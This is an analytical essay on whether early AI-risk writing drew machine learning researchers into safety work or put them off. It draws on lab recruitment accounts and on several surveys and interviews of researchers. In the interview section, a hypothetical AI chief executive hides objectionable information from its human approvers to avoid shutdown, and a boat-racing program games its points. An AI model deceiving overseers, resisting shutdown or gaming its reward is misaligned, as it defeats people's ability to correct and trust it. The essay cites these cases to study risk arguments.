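Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025) asked Altman how OpenAI had hired so many of the best researchers, often for less money than competitors offered. He said the pitch was to come and build AGI. Because this was heretical, it "filter[ed] out 99% of the world" and left the talented, original thinkers. He said a company building the ten-thousandth photo-sharing app would find it really hard to recruit.

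There is a sensible argument that a new laboratory can hire the few dozen people it needs without the profession's approval, because the stigma around AGI drives away rival employers as well as candidates. Suppose that one researcher in a hundred badly wants to work on AGI and hardly any other employer will pay for it. The laboratory can then choose among all of those people with little competition, whereas for an ordinary project it would have to bid against every other employer for the rest.

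Legg used a version of this filter at DeepMind. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose to see how they reacted, since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art.

Altman's explanation also suffers from selection bias, because Bloomberg does not interview founders whose heretical pitch failed to attract talented people. Heresy was not the only attraction either. By 2023 Altman was describing Musk as a "talent magnet" for early OpenAI, in the words of Fortune (2023). Nor did Altman rely on the filter to recruit Sutskever, whom he pursued so persistently that he later joked about stalking him. The filter also loosens as a company grows. In 2023 about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's staff, belonged to the group Legg had started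 for employees interested in AGI.

MIRI more or less tried to recruit for safety research the same way, by looking for brilliant young mathematicians so committed that they would turn down Google, but it found only a few. Legg told Patel that at DeepMind, too, it was "always really hard" to hire people to work on AGI safety in the early days. DeepMind's first such hire, around 2013, had already published on the subject but would work on it only part-time, because he feared that giving up his work on making AI systems more capable would damage his career.

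That man had already passed the filter, and he still did not want the job full-time. Someone who joined DeepMind to build AGI had to hold one unpopular belief, that AGI was possible, and could publish results that other researchers admired, such as a program that played Atari games. Someone who joined to make AGI safe had to believe that it was possible, that it was dangerous, and that useful work could start now, and had much less to show colleagues afterwards. A filter only selects people who are already willing. DeepMind's approach might have worked for safety if a well-funded group had been able to offer experiments like those in "Concrete Problems" several years earlier, but the early writers were not offering any.

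The AGI pitch may also have selected for people who were comfortable with the risk, since applicants who heard Legg's warnings and joined anyway were probably more excited than frightened, or at least thought the danger was manageable. Legg himself told TIME that there was a 70% chance of solving the problem by 2028.

### Scoring the laboratories

One reason to count these recruits as a success is that the two companies employed many early safety researchers. Leike, Krakovna and Nanda went to DeepMind, and Amodei and Christiano went to OpenAI. The companies also collaborated on the 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned a backflip from human judgements. Legg, a co-author of that work, told Patel that DeepMind, as the first AGI company, had always had an AGI safety group, and he thought its papers had lent the subject some credibility. He also led the company's technical safety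 team, so he is a safety researcher by any ordinary definition. But not everyone on a laboratory's safety team is a gain, since DeepMind's first safety hire was already in the field when he arrived and continued his capabilities work afterwards.

Critics charge that the companies also sped up the danger. Legg told Patel, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but perhaps only a bit. He pointed out that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image collection behind the contest AlexNet won, which did much to attract investment. He also said that researchers about to publish a good idea regularly find that somebody else has it too. He acknowledged that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had changed some people's minds and that the company could take on bigger projects than university groups. Legg has an obvious interest in a small estimate, though his point about simultaneous discovery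 is fair.

Hassabis is harder on himself. According to TBPN Digest, he told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he secured a ban on weapons applications and an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI. Mallaby concedes that Hassabis has not fully kept the military promise, and Millicosm's reviewer says that the committee no longer exists. The Wire's review also counts OpenAI's non-profit board among the governance experiments that failed. In August 2026, AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reported that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of DeepMind to become its chair.

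Hassabis had hoped that the best AI developers would work on one team, so that nobody would have to hurry, but OpenAI's founding ended that hope. In 2022 OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Mallaby thinks that the incentives for caution collapsed once ChatGPT became popular, and he leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, because so much of Mallaby's own evidence concerns choices that Altman and Musk made.

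Yudkowsky considers OpenAI a disaster. He has publicly blamed Musk for launching it and so destroying a growing spirit of cooperation. It is less clear whether he blames himself. In one online discussion, a critic claimed that, by Yudkowsky's own admission, his main achievement was to interest many people in AI and help create both companies, which made matters dramatically worse by his own standards. Another participant vaguely remembered him saying things like that, but the only example they gave was a post blaming Musk.

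The second participant nonetheless defended the outcome. Ten years earlier, they had expected AGI to come from finance, or from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook that would build it blindly for money. They thought it was much better for OpenAI and DeepMind to lead, and they credited Yudkowsky with this.

The trouble with this defence is that Google bought DeepMind four years after its founding, and Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. The companies this person feared ended up owning one laboratory and funding the other. The defence now depends on the people inside, some of whom know the arguments and take them seriously. There is some evidence for this in a 2026 statement published by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories include co-founders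 and chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Signing a statement takes little effort, and some of these people had spent a decade racing one another, but bankers with no history of worrying about AGI would have been less likely to write it.

### How the verdict can flip

Whether the early writing looks like a success can depend on whether we count safety researchers or the total years they work before AGI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without these laboratories AGI would arrive in 2045 and an average of 100 people would work on safety from 2015 until then, for a total of 3,000 researcher-years. If with the laboratories AGI arrives in 2030 but the average rises to 400, the total is 6,000, and the writing looks like a success on both measures. If the average rises only to 150, the total is 2,250, and the writing has done harm by that measure, although it still brought in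 more safety researchers.

Researcher-years are a crude measure. A year spent experimenting on a capable system may be worth several years of theory, which favours working at the laboratories. But laws and international agreements take time however many people work on them, and that is a reason to favour delay. It is also not always possible to classify work as either safety or acceleration. OpenAI trained ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method early safety researchers had used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, so one of their best contributions also helped to make the product that intensified the race.

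In the strict sense of recruitment, it seems best to count Legg, at least in part, and the laboratory researchers who would not otherwise have worked on safety, but not Altman or Hassabis, who never moved into safety research. Any acceleration of AI development is a separate harm, which counts against the writing when judging whether it made humanity safer. Making humanity safer was Yudkowsky's only reason for wanting recruits.

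The choice also affects how to count Bengio, the best example of a researcher whom progress in AI persuaded after argument had failed. If the early writing helped to start OpenAI, it contributed indirectly to the chatbot that changed his mind, and its admirers could claim him as a recruit. Yudkowsky could reply that Bengio joined because the danger had come closer, whereas the writing was meant to get people like him to start while it was still far away.

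## Whether the manner of the writing or the claim itself put researchers off

Suppose that in 2010 somebody had published the argument about superintelligence in sober technical prose, with no paperclips and no talk of a singularity. If the style of the early writing put machine learning researchers off, more of them would have taken up the subject, some of them years before Bengio did. If they rejected the claim that such a system could bring catastrophe, a better text would have won over few of them.

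Manner here includes tone, vocabulary and place of publication, and the claim is what the writer wants readers to believe. Researchers may also have objected to the writer, because they did not think a blogger or a philosopher had the standing to tell them about AI. In practice these objections overlap. When a researcher calls a text "speculative", the complaint may be about the thought experiments, the prediction of extinction or the author's lack of machine learning papers. Ng's remark about Mars and most of the answers Kruel received concerned the claim, but few of those researchers were reacting to any particular text.

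From 2022 onwards, a few people put versions of the argument to working researchers and recorded how they reacted.

### Eight introductions to AI safety

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, ran a pilot study with Collin Burns in 2022. They picked authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences of the previous year and showed them introductions to AI safety. The 28 who took part rated the materials from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them.

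Their favourite was "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates came next, then an article in which Sam Bowman urged language researchers to take safety seriously, John Schulman's replies to frequent arguments about alignment, Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" (2014) and a talk by Paul Christiano. The least popular were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning and, in last place, a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Gates notes that effective altruists tend to like the bottom three very much.

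In their written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. They also repeatedly objected to philosophical approaches and to an emphasis on fears or existential risk. These complaints concern the messenger, the manner and the claim, so the comments alone don't show which mattered most.

The ranking helps a little. Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano, who all co-wrote "Concrete Problems", came first, fourth and sixth, so good standing in machine learning did not guarantee a good rating. Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second. One reader of the results proposed repeating the study with the names changed, so that Cotra's essay appeared under the name of a respected machine learning researcher. Gates agreed that standing probably mattered but lacked the time, money and access to researchers to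 test it.

The most damaging objection to the pilot is that researchers may have liked the winning text because it made the least controversial claim. A commenter on Gates's report pointed out that Steinhardt's winning posts mostly argue that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and that only part of the last post deals with risk. Steinhardt does not explicitly say that AI could wipe out humanity. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each text, so an article that had nothing to do with danger could in principle have won. If so, the pilot supports the people who think that the claim itself put researchers off.

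But in the talk that came second, Gates (2022) does argue that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and quotes Bostrom on instrumental convergence and Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The talk begins with the history of deep learning and the latest language models. Gates then cites a survey in which the median researcher put a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction, and describes a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points. The extinction argument comes only after that, with a warning that it is not about malicious machines like the Terminator. An audience of machine learning authors apparently didn't mind Bostrom's reasoning when it followed examples they recognised.

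Participants could see that Gates was running the survey and had yet to pay them, which may have influenced their answers. Gates doubted that this made much difference, because they criticised the materials freely. The talk may also have interested them more than an argument alone would have, because it was partly about interviews with researchers like themselves.

Russell's piece was the only one of the eight from 2008–2014, and its ratings were in the middle. Readers agreed with it about as much as with Gates, Bowman and Schulman, but found it less informative than Gates's talk or Bowman's article. Nobody rated a text by Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Gates and Burns had also chosen short materials, mostly meant for machine learning researchers, so their selection left out most of what critics of the early writing complain about.

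### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers by video for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five came from the author lists of two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented them with plain-language versions of two arguments central to the early writing.

In one, an owner tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody yet knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics that a program can optimise, so a highly intelligent system may pursue something its designers did not intend, which is dangerous. In the other, which describes instrumental convergence without using the term, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it leaves out whatever might make them object.

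Of the 97 researchers, 55 accepted the argument about designers' intentions at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did. For the argument about shutdown, 55 accepted it and 36 never did. The manner of the early writing can hardly explain these refusals, because the researchers were responding to a polite interviewer who took questions. Their usual reasons were that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, that people would test systems before releasing them, that humans have conflicting aims too, and that nobody would design an objective so badly. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had answers to most of these objections, but the objections are to the claim itself, and a more careful style would not have removed them.

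Accepting the argument did not do much for recruitment either. Of the 55 people who told Gates whether they would work on alignment, three already did and 13 were possibly interested, nearly all on condition that they could learn more, find a specific research question or get some incentive. These figures are probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. Among the 50 who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument about designers' intentions were interested or already doing such work, compared with 31% of those who did not accept it. The people who said no mostly had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems first.

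Beliefs about when AGI would arrive made a clearer difference. Nobody who said it would never come was interested in working on alignment, and people were less interested the later they expected it.

About five months later Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work. The 51% is weak evidence that the interviews persuaded people. Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had moved, and researchers who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed, and the release of Google's PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2 in the meantime could have changed anyone's beliefs about AI.

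The 15% is closer to what matters for recruitment, though a new action at work may be much less than a change of career. None of the 12 had expressed an interest in alignment research during the interview. They had either said no or not answered the question, so people's stated interest was evidently a poor guide to what they would do. That 12 of 82 people did something different after one conversation suggests that a patient explanation in person could reach some researchers.

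### Conversations with academics

Marius Hobbhahn's evidence is less systematic but comes from a wider range of settings. As a master's and doctoral student in Tübingen, a German centre of machine learning research, he talked about AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, from undergraduates to professors, most of them doctoral students. Some conversations were long, and others lasted a few minutes at a poster that invited questions about AI safety.

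Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they disliked alarmism. When he began with existential risk, they took him less seriously, and some suspected him of wanting attention or of Pascal's mugging, in which someone uses enormous stakes to make a tiny probability seem compelling. They were curious when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of working out what happens inside a neural network. He could ask them to consider how good the language model GPT-3 already was and what might go wrong with a similar system in ten years if nobody understood it. Many replied, more or less, that someone should work on that.

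This looks like strong evidence against the manner of the early writing, but Hobbhahn's explanation partly concerns the claim. He is sceptical when people say that nuclear power stations or fertiliser will end civilisation, mostly because he cannot think of a detailed way for it to happen. A researcher who hears the word "extinction" without a mechanism is in the same position. The early writers did describe mechanisms at great length, but theirs involved ideal agents maximising utility, while Hobbhahn's involved neural networks of the kind his listeners trained every day. It is hard to say whether that is a difference of manner or of claim, because the conclusion is the same but the listener has to accept different premises to reach it.

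His observation about formats is more clearly about manner. He found that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers tended not to take blog posts seriously, but would take a paper seriously even if nobody had reviewed it. "Concrete Problems" was among the papers he sent them. Most of the Singularity Institute's arguments had appeared as blog posts, so if he is right, some researchers would have discounted them before reading them. He did not try the same text in both formats, though, and papers also tend to make more modest claims than blog posts.

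Senior people dismissed the subject more quickly than students. Hobbhahn thought this was because professors had built their reputations on other subjects, had seen earlier enthusiasm for AI come to nothing, and had little reason to defer to a student. The last reason concerns who was making the argument. But he had spoken to only a handful of professors, and in Gates's interviews the researchers who accepted both of Gates's arguments had a notably higher h-index, a measure of how much someone has published and how often others cite it, than those who did not. More eminent researchers therefore aren't always more dismissive, though Gates's sample was mostly young, with a median age of about 30.

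Researchers who agreed with Hobbhahn still had good reason not to move into AI safety. They needed publications and citations to get their next job, and they knew that other academics often saw the field as "not serious" or too abstract. Many preferred to describe their existing work as safety research rather than change it. Above all, they wanted to know how to combine safety with an academic career.

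This gives critics of the early writing a better argument than the one about tone. The writing may not have stopped individual researchers from seeing the point, but if it gave the subject a poor reputation, it made the point harder to act on. Hobbhahn doesn't say where the reputation came from, and the field's small size and lack of suitable places to publish would have discouraged young researchers anyway.

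He eventually stopped trying to persuade people to work on safety, because even those who agreed that the problem was very important rarely changed what they did. Instead, he explained why others worked on it, described some ways to get started, and hoped for the best. In a later note he guessed that probably fewer than one person in ten changed their actions meaningfully or began spreading the message. By then he was talking mostly with lawmakers, journalists and people in civil society, so the figure is not an estimate for machine learning researchers.

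### Researchers who never met the argument

Many researchers may not have known the early writing well enough to be put off by either its manner or its claim. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers.

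Field asked respondents how well they knew various terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence (70% among academics) and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well. Field's abstract gives this as the share who had "heard of" the term, which understates how many had come across it.

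Not knowing a technical term is normal in a large discipline, and 41% of Field's respondents were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, which are textbook material in machine learning. But instrumental convergence is a good test of whether someone has read the early writing. Omohundro described the idea in 2008 and it is central to *Superintelligence*, so someone who had read either author carefully, or much of LessWrong, would probably recognise it. If most of Field's respondents had at best heard the phrase, ten years after Bostrom's book and after ChatGPT had put AI risk in the newspapers, researchers in 2012 are unlikely to have read enough to be put off by the style. Gates's interviews suggest the same. In early 2022, 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some sense, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

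The early writing failed with such people because it never reached them, not because of its manner or its claim. The institute had mostly aimed it at other readers. A clearer or more respectable text would also have needed to appear where they would see it, such as at a conference or in a journal.

There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. People can know an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of Field's respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge on their own in sufficiently advanced AI. A reputation can also reach people who never read the texts that caused it. A student might avoid a subject because a supervisor laughed at it, even if neither had read Yudkowsky.

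Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. People who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Causation could also run the other way, because people who are worried about AI read about it. The safety researchers in the sample strengthen the correlation but provide no evidence about what persuades others.

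Field's survey also included a small experiment. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that AGI is too far away to worry about, then read a short, randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again. The passages came from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"; "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies; Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which vividly describes rapid AI progress in the near future; and, as the control, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

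Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, but their opinions shifted only slightly towards concern, by too little to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's dramatic passage and Russell's calm one had much the same effect. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether better writing changes minds, and at first sight it suggests that better writing does not.

The experiment was probably too small to detect a difference between the passages, though. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they divided evenly. With answers as spread out as theirs, comparing the final scores of two such groups would reliably detect only a gap of about one point on the five-point scale, roughly the distance between "neutral" and "agree". A few minutes' reading would rarely produce a gap that large. Field also points out that the survey does not measure whether opinions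 shifted later, and that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

The readers' comments are more revealing than the averages. One criticized the manner, complaining of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but also the claim, saying there was no evidence. Another, apparently responding to Aschenbrenner, compared the reasoning to Kurzweil's and objected to predicting human-level intelligence from the growth of computing power. Kurzweil's name still discredited an argument about AI for that reader, but the complaint was about the extrapolation rather than the prose.

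### Agreement without urgency

Larger surveys suggest that many researchers do accept a version of the claim. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has asked authors at top AI conferences about Russell's 2014 argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In its 2016 survey, two-thirds of respondents thought the argument described at least a moderately important problem, but only a third thought the problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field.

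*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, found a similar pattern among 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. Of those who answered questions about Russell's argument, 41% called the problem very important and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. More than half thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they generally did not think it more valuable to work on now. The profession does not simply reject the claim, since between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

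These answers deserve somewhat less weight because it is easy to agree in a survey that a professor's argument points at an important problem. But they suggest that a well-written version of the argument from a clearly qualified author wins a good deal of agreement but much less willingness to work on the problem. The early writing would presumably have met the same reluctance even if Russell had written it.

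*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) offers a more technical explanation for the lack of urgency. It describes AI practitioners as "either oblivious to the AI-alignment problem" or apparently indifferent to it. One reason it gives is that the existing literature, including Bostrom's paperclip argument, does not separate dangerous kinds of failure from safe ones. It considers a theory that applies to every system without limit vacuous. It proposes a narrower definition of the problem, together with a proof that most machine learning algorithms now in use do not suffer from it. Someone who holds this view might enjoy Yudkowsky's prose and still see no reason to change projects.

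The claim has also become easier to believe, though the texts of 2008–2014 have not changed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman's panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion, which would also start with AI automating AI research. Academics were still more doubtful than company researchers about explosive growth, perhaps because they see less of the latest systems, or because people who expect such growth are more likely to join a company. The 25 were not a random sample, but the difference between 2009 and 2025 is hard to attribute to better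 writing.

### An experiment that could separate manner, claim and messenger

None of these studies can settle what put researchers off between 2008 and 2014. The only text they tested from the period was Russell's, and he was an established professor. Gates and Burns measured liking, Field measured agreement, and only Gates asked, in follow-up emails, whether people had done anything. The readings differed in style, claim and author, so participants could have preferred Steinhardt to Carlsmith for any of these reasons.

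A better experiment would present one argument, such as instrumental convergence, in eight versions of equal length, covering every combination of three differences. Half the versions would use the manner of the early writing, with paperclips and a hypothetical superintelligence, and half would use examples from systems that researchers have trained. Half would stop at the claim that AI systems will be hard to correct, and half would go on to human extinction. Half would appear under the name of a well-known machine learning professor, and half under that of a writer with no academic post. To avoid deceiving anyone, the two could write all the texts together and agree that either name may appear alone. Each researcher would receive one version at random, or an unrelated article as a control.

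Independent readers should first check that the versions differ only as intended. This is hard to achieve, since replacing paperclips with a boat-racing program changes the evidence as well as the tone. Readers could rate how well each version supports its conclusion, and the authors could revise them until the ratings matched.

Researchers would state their views before and after reading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did something like this with the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, and compared people who already knew the subject with those who did not. That comparison matters here too, because researchers who already know the paperclip thought experiment may have settled on an opinion. It would also help to ask participants what they think their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked language researchers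 for their own views and for guesses about everyone else's, and found that on some questions they greatly underestimated how many others agreed with them. If researchers privately accept the danger but expect colleagues to laugh at it, the subject's reputation is doing harm that questions about their own views would not reveal.

The experiment should measure what people do. Each text could end by offering researchers a short course, a small grant or a conversation with someone in the field, and the organisers could check two years later who had published on safety. Because few people act on such offers, the sample would have to be large. If 2% of the readers of one kind of text accepted and 4% of the readers of the other did, the experiment would need about 2,300 participants to detect the difference reliably. At Field's response rate of roughly 10%, that means inviting some 23,000 people.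 That is a lot, but AI Impacts got 2,778 responses in 2023.

If researchers took up the offer less often whenever the text mentioned extinction, regardless of its style or author, that would support the people who blame the claim. If the paperclip versions did worse than versions with the same conclusion and author, critics of the early writing would have the evidence they now lack. Either result would describe only researchers who have used ChatGPT. A professor in 2010 had seen nothing like it and might have rejected all eight versions.

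## How many were drawn in and how many were put off

Nobody counted how many people the early writing drew in or put off between 2008 and 2014, and even a perfect experiment on today's researchers could not tell us. The available evidence is a detailed survey of people who did get involved, a series of polls on what AI researchers think about the risks, and rough head counts of the safety field. None of these lets us identify the people who turned away, so we can at best calculate how many there would have to be for the harm to equal the benefit.

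### The Open Philanthropy survey

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked to improve the long-term future, or wanted to, and asked what had led them to it. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity recommended people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, and who had mostly come to their attention since mid-2017. As a rough test, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being magically barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200, or a donation of that size, for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, and 217 of them (nearly 90%) completed it.

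Eli Rose, who ran the survey, sorted the 217 respondents by the work they seemed likely to do (Rose 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*). Technical AI work was only one group among many. Others included AI policy, other AI work such as forecasting, government policy, research on global priorities, and building the effective altruism movement. Many respondents were too young to have settled on a career, and only 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence of what draws people to the wider cause, but much weaker evidence of what draws machine learning researchers to safety research.

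Respondents rated 34 influences that Open Philanthropy had listed in advance. The list covered organisations, pieces of writing, and places to talk, such as forums and local groups. Ratings ran from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot to have positive impact". Slight help scored 1 point, help scored 3 and a lot of help scored 10, while hindrance scored the equivalent negative numbers. Nobody could use either extreme rating more than three times. If someone chose both "slightly hindered" and "helped", Open Philanthropy averaged the two, (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1. It then added up the points from all respondents, so one person whom Yudkowsky's essays had helped a lot would cancel out ten whom they had slightly hindered.

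Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Bostrom's works and Yudkowsky's works were among seven influences that came near the top on several measures, alongside 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute and the philosopher Peter Singer's works. LessWrong did well on some measures and worse on others. Rose concluded that a few authors had mattered as much to these people as whole organisations had.

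No single influence earned more than 10% of the points. All writing together earned 20–30%, while organisations earned 60–70%. When respondents described their biggest influences in their own words, Rose gave about 15% of the credit that could be assigned to a category to writing and about 30% to conversations with particular people. The early writing's full contribution was probably larger than its share of that 15%, because Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, but the survey can't show how much larger.

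Open Philanthropy also classified how respondents first came across effective altruism or neighbouring ideas, such as rationality and existential risk. Personal contact was the most common route. About 4% named a class at school or university, and fewer named Bostrom, which surprised Rose. LessWrong and the Harry Potter serial had introduced a larger share of this group than of effective altruists in general. It seems that Bostrom mostly persuaded people who had already found the subject some other way, while Yudkowsky's fiction and essays also brought in newcomers. Muehlhauser seems to have been right to rate the serial highly as a recruiting tool, at least for the sort of student he wanted.

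Open Philanthropy's figures have some known weaknesses even as a record of what helped. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth named one organisation or text among the top influences on their lives when they answered freely, then preferred a different one when they saw the list. Rose suspected that some people had answered "do I like this?" rather than "did this help you?" Open Philanthropy could also see who had given which answers, and it funded some of the organisations on the list.

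When respondents first met these ideas matters more for judging the early writing. The median respondent did so in 2015, at age 20, and Rose thought most of the influence recorded in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018, so the survey largely missed the generation of Soares and Leike. It mostly shows how books and blog posts from before 2014 affected students who read them once deep learning was well under way and who had other routes into the field. At least 13 of the 217 had found two of these circles separately, such as Bostrom's work and effective altruism, before realising they were connected. Rose thought the true number was higher, because nobody had asked respondents about this. Such people might well have entered the field without one of the two.

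### Complaints from the people who stayed

Few respondents thought anything on the list had harmed them. For all but a few of the 34 influences, hindrance made up less than 10% of the points. Rose classed ten of the 34 as rationalist, meaning that they belonged to the circle around LessWrong. Respondents were more likely to dislike these than the other influences, and more likely to think they had been a hindrance. But some rationalist items scored highly, and the item with the worst score was not a rationalist one. Only 17% of the non-neutral opinions of it were positive. Open Philanthropy did not publish these scores item by item, so readers cannot tell whether Yudkowsky's own writing was among the disliked items.

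Rose warns that the survey is "primarily data about success stories". It captures very little about people who started towards this work and left, or who might have started but never did. Rose expected it to include some people whom an influence had partly put off, but nobody whom it had put off entirely, because they would not have been invited.

The low rate of complaint among those who stayed therefore proves little about how many left. But a text that irritates its admirers has probably irritated other people more, so the extra negative reactions to rationalist items are weak evidence that those items also drove away more people, though they can't be used to estimate how many.

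A much larger survey from the same year has the same gap. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys effective altruists, received roughly 2,200 responses to its *EA Survey 2020*. When asked which listed factors had harmed their involvement, 57.5% chose none. Highly engaged members were more likely than others to name LessWrong, but also more likely to name personal contacts, which suggests that people mainly complain about what they know well. For every factor, fewer than 15% of those who had dealt with it thought it had made them less likely to stay involved. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people strongly put off by a factor might already have left. It added that people avoid things they expect to dislike, so even if a forum benefited everyone who used it, sending more people there might not help them.

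The head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, has a gloomier view. A 2024 appeal for donations by the head of Lightcone said that the harms done by its wider social circle were probably about as large as the benefits, "with unclear overall sign". Fundraising appeals rarely include such an admission, though the same sentence credits Lightcone with reducing those harms. The harms also include much besides lost recruits, so this is a judgement on a bigger question. Still, the head of Lightcone has hosted these arguments for years and does not think the success stories settle the matter.

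### Newer recruits

Later recruits seem to have been drawn in by other means. By 2024 around six in ten people in effective altruism credited 80,000 Hours with getting them involved, and nearly half credited personal contacts. Those figures cover the whole movement, including people who work on global poverty or animal welfare. Surveys of people entering safety research have tended to cover their plans and obstacles. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* includes a survey of 61 people who had taken an introductory course on AGI safety. Most of them wanted a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two planned to apply for their own funding. The survey does not show how many of the 61 would have taken the course without Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

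Yudkowsky's influence continued after 2014. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher whom Lightcone quotes, would not be surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of a single despairing post that Yudkowsky published that first April. Wentworth based this on occasional conversations with newcomers, who were presumably LessWrong readers. The release of ChatGPT in the middle of that year may also have drawn people in. If Wentworth is even half right, people were still entering the field because of Yudkowsky's willingness to sound extreme long after the period that critics complain about.

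AI safety no longer lacks junior recruits. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, MATS, a programme that pairs people early in their careers with experienced safety researchers, had about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier and was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Whatever caused the shortage that Leike described in 2018 is evidently not discouraging many students now.

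Organisations known to work on safety employed an estimated 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of people working on policy and other non-technical questions rose from about 100 to about 500, bringing the total to roughly 1,100. These figures are estimated organisation by organisation and can easily miss people such as professors who work on safety part-time. Even with a generous correction, the field would be small, and most of its members joined years after *Superintelligence* came out. The early writing can therefore have recruited only a minority of them directly. Any larger effect was on the few people who built the organisations that hired the rest.

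### Whether the harm lasted

If the early writing had given the subject a lasting bad name among machine learning researchers, their opinions might show it. Polls go back to 2012, when the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom began asking four groups about the future of AI. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied. Two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, one was a Greek association of AI researchers, and one was the 100 most cited authors in the field, of whom 29 replied. AI Impacts later asked similar questions of researchers who had published at leading conferences.

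| Poll | Who answered | Chance that advanced AI turns out extremely badly | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 18% on average, 8% among the most cited authors | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 5% (median) | About half |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 5% (median) | 69% |
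| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 5% (median) | 70% |

The figures from 2012–13 are not comparable with the others because they are averages rather than medians, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. Two of Müller and Bostrom's groups had also chosen to attend conferences on the poll's subject. The group of most cited authors is the fairest comparison, but it had only 29 people. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part because he thought the questions biased and a waste of time, so even this early poll is missing some of the most dismissive people.

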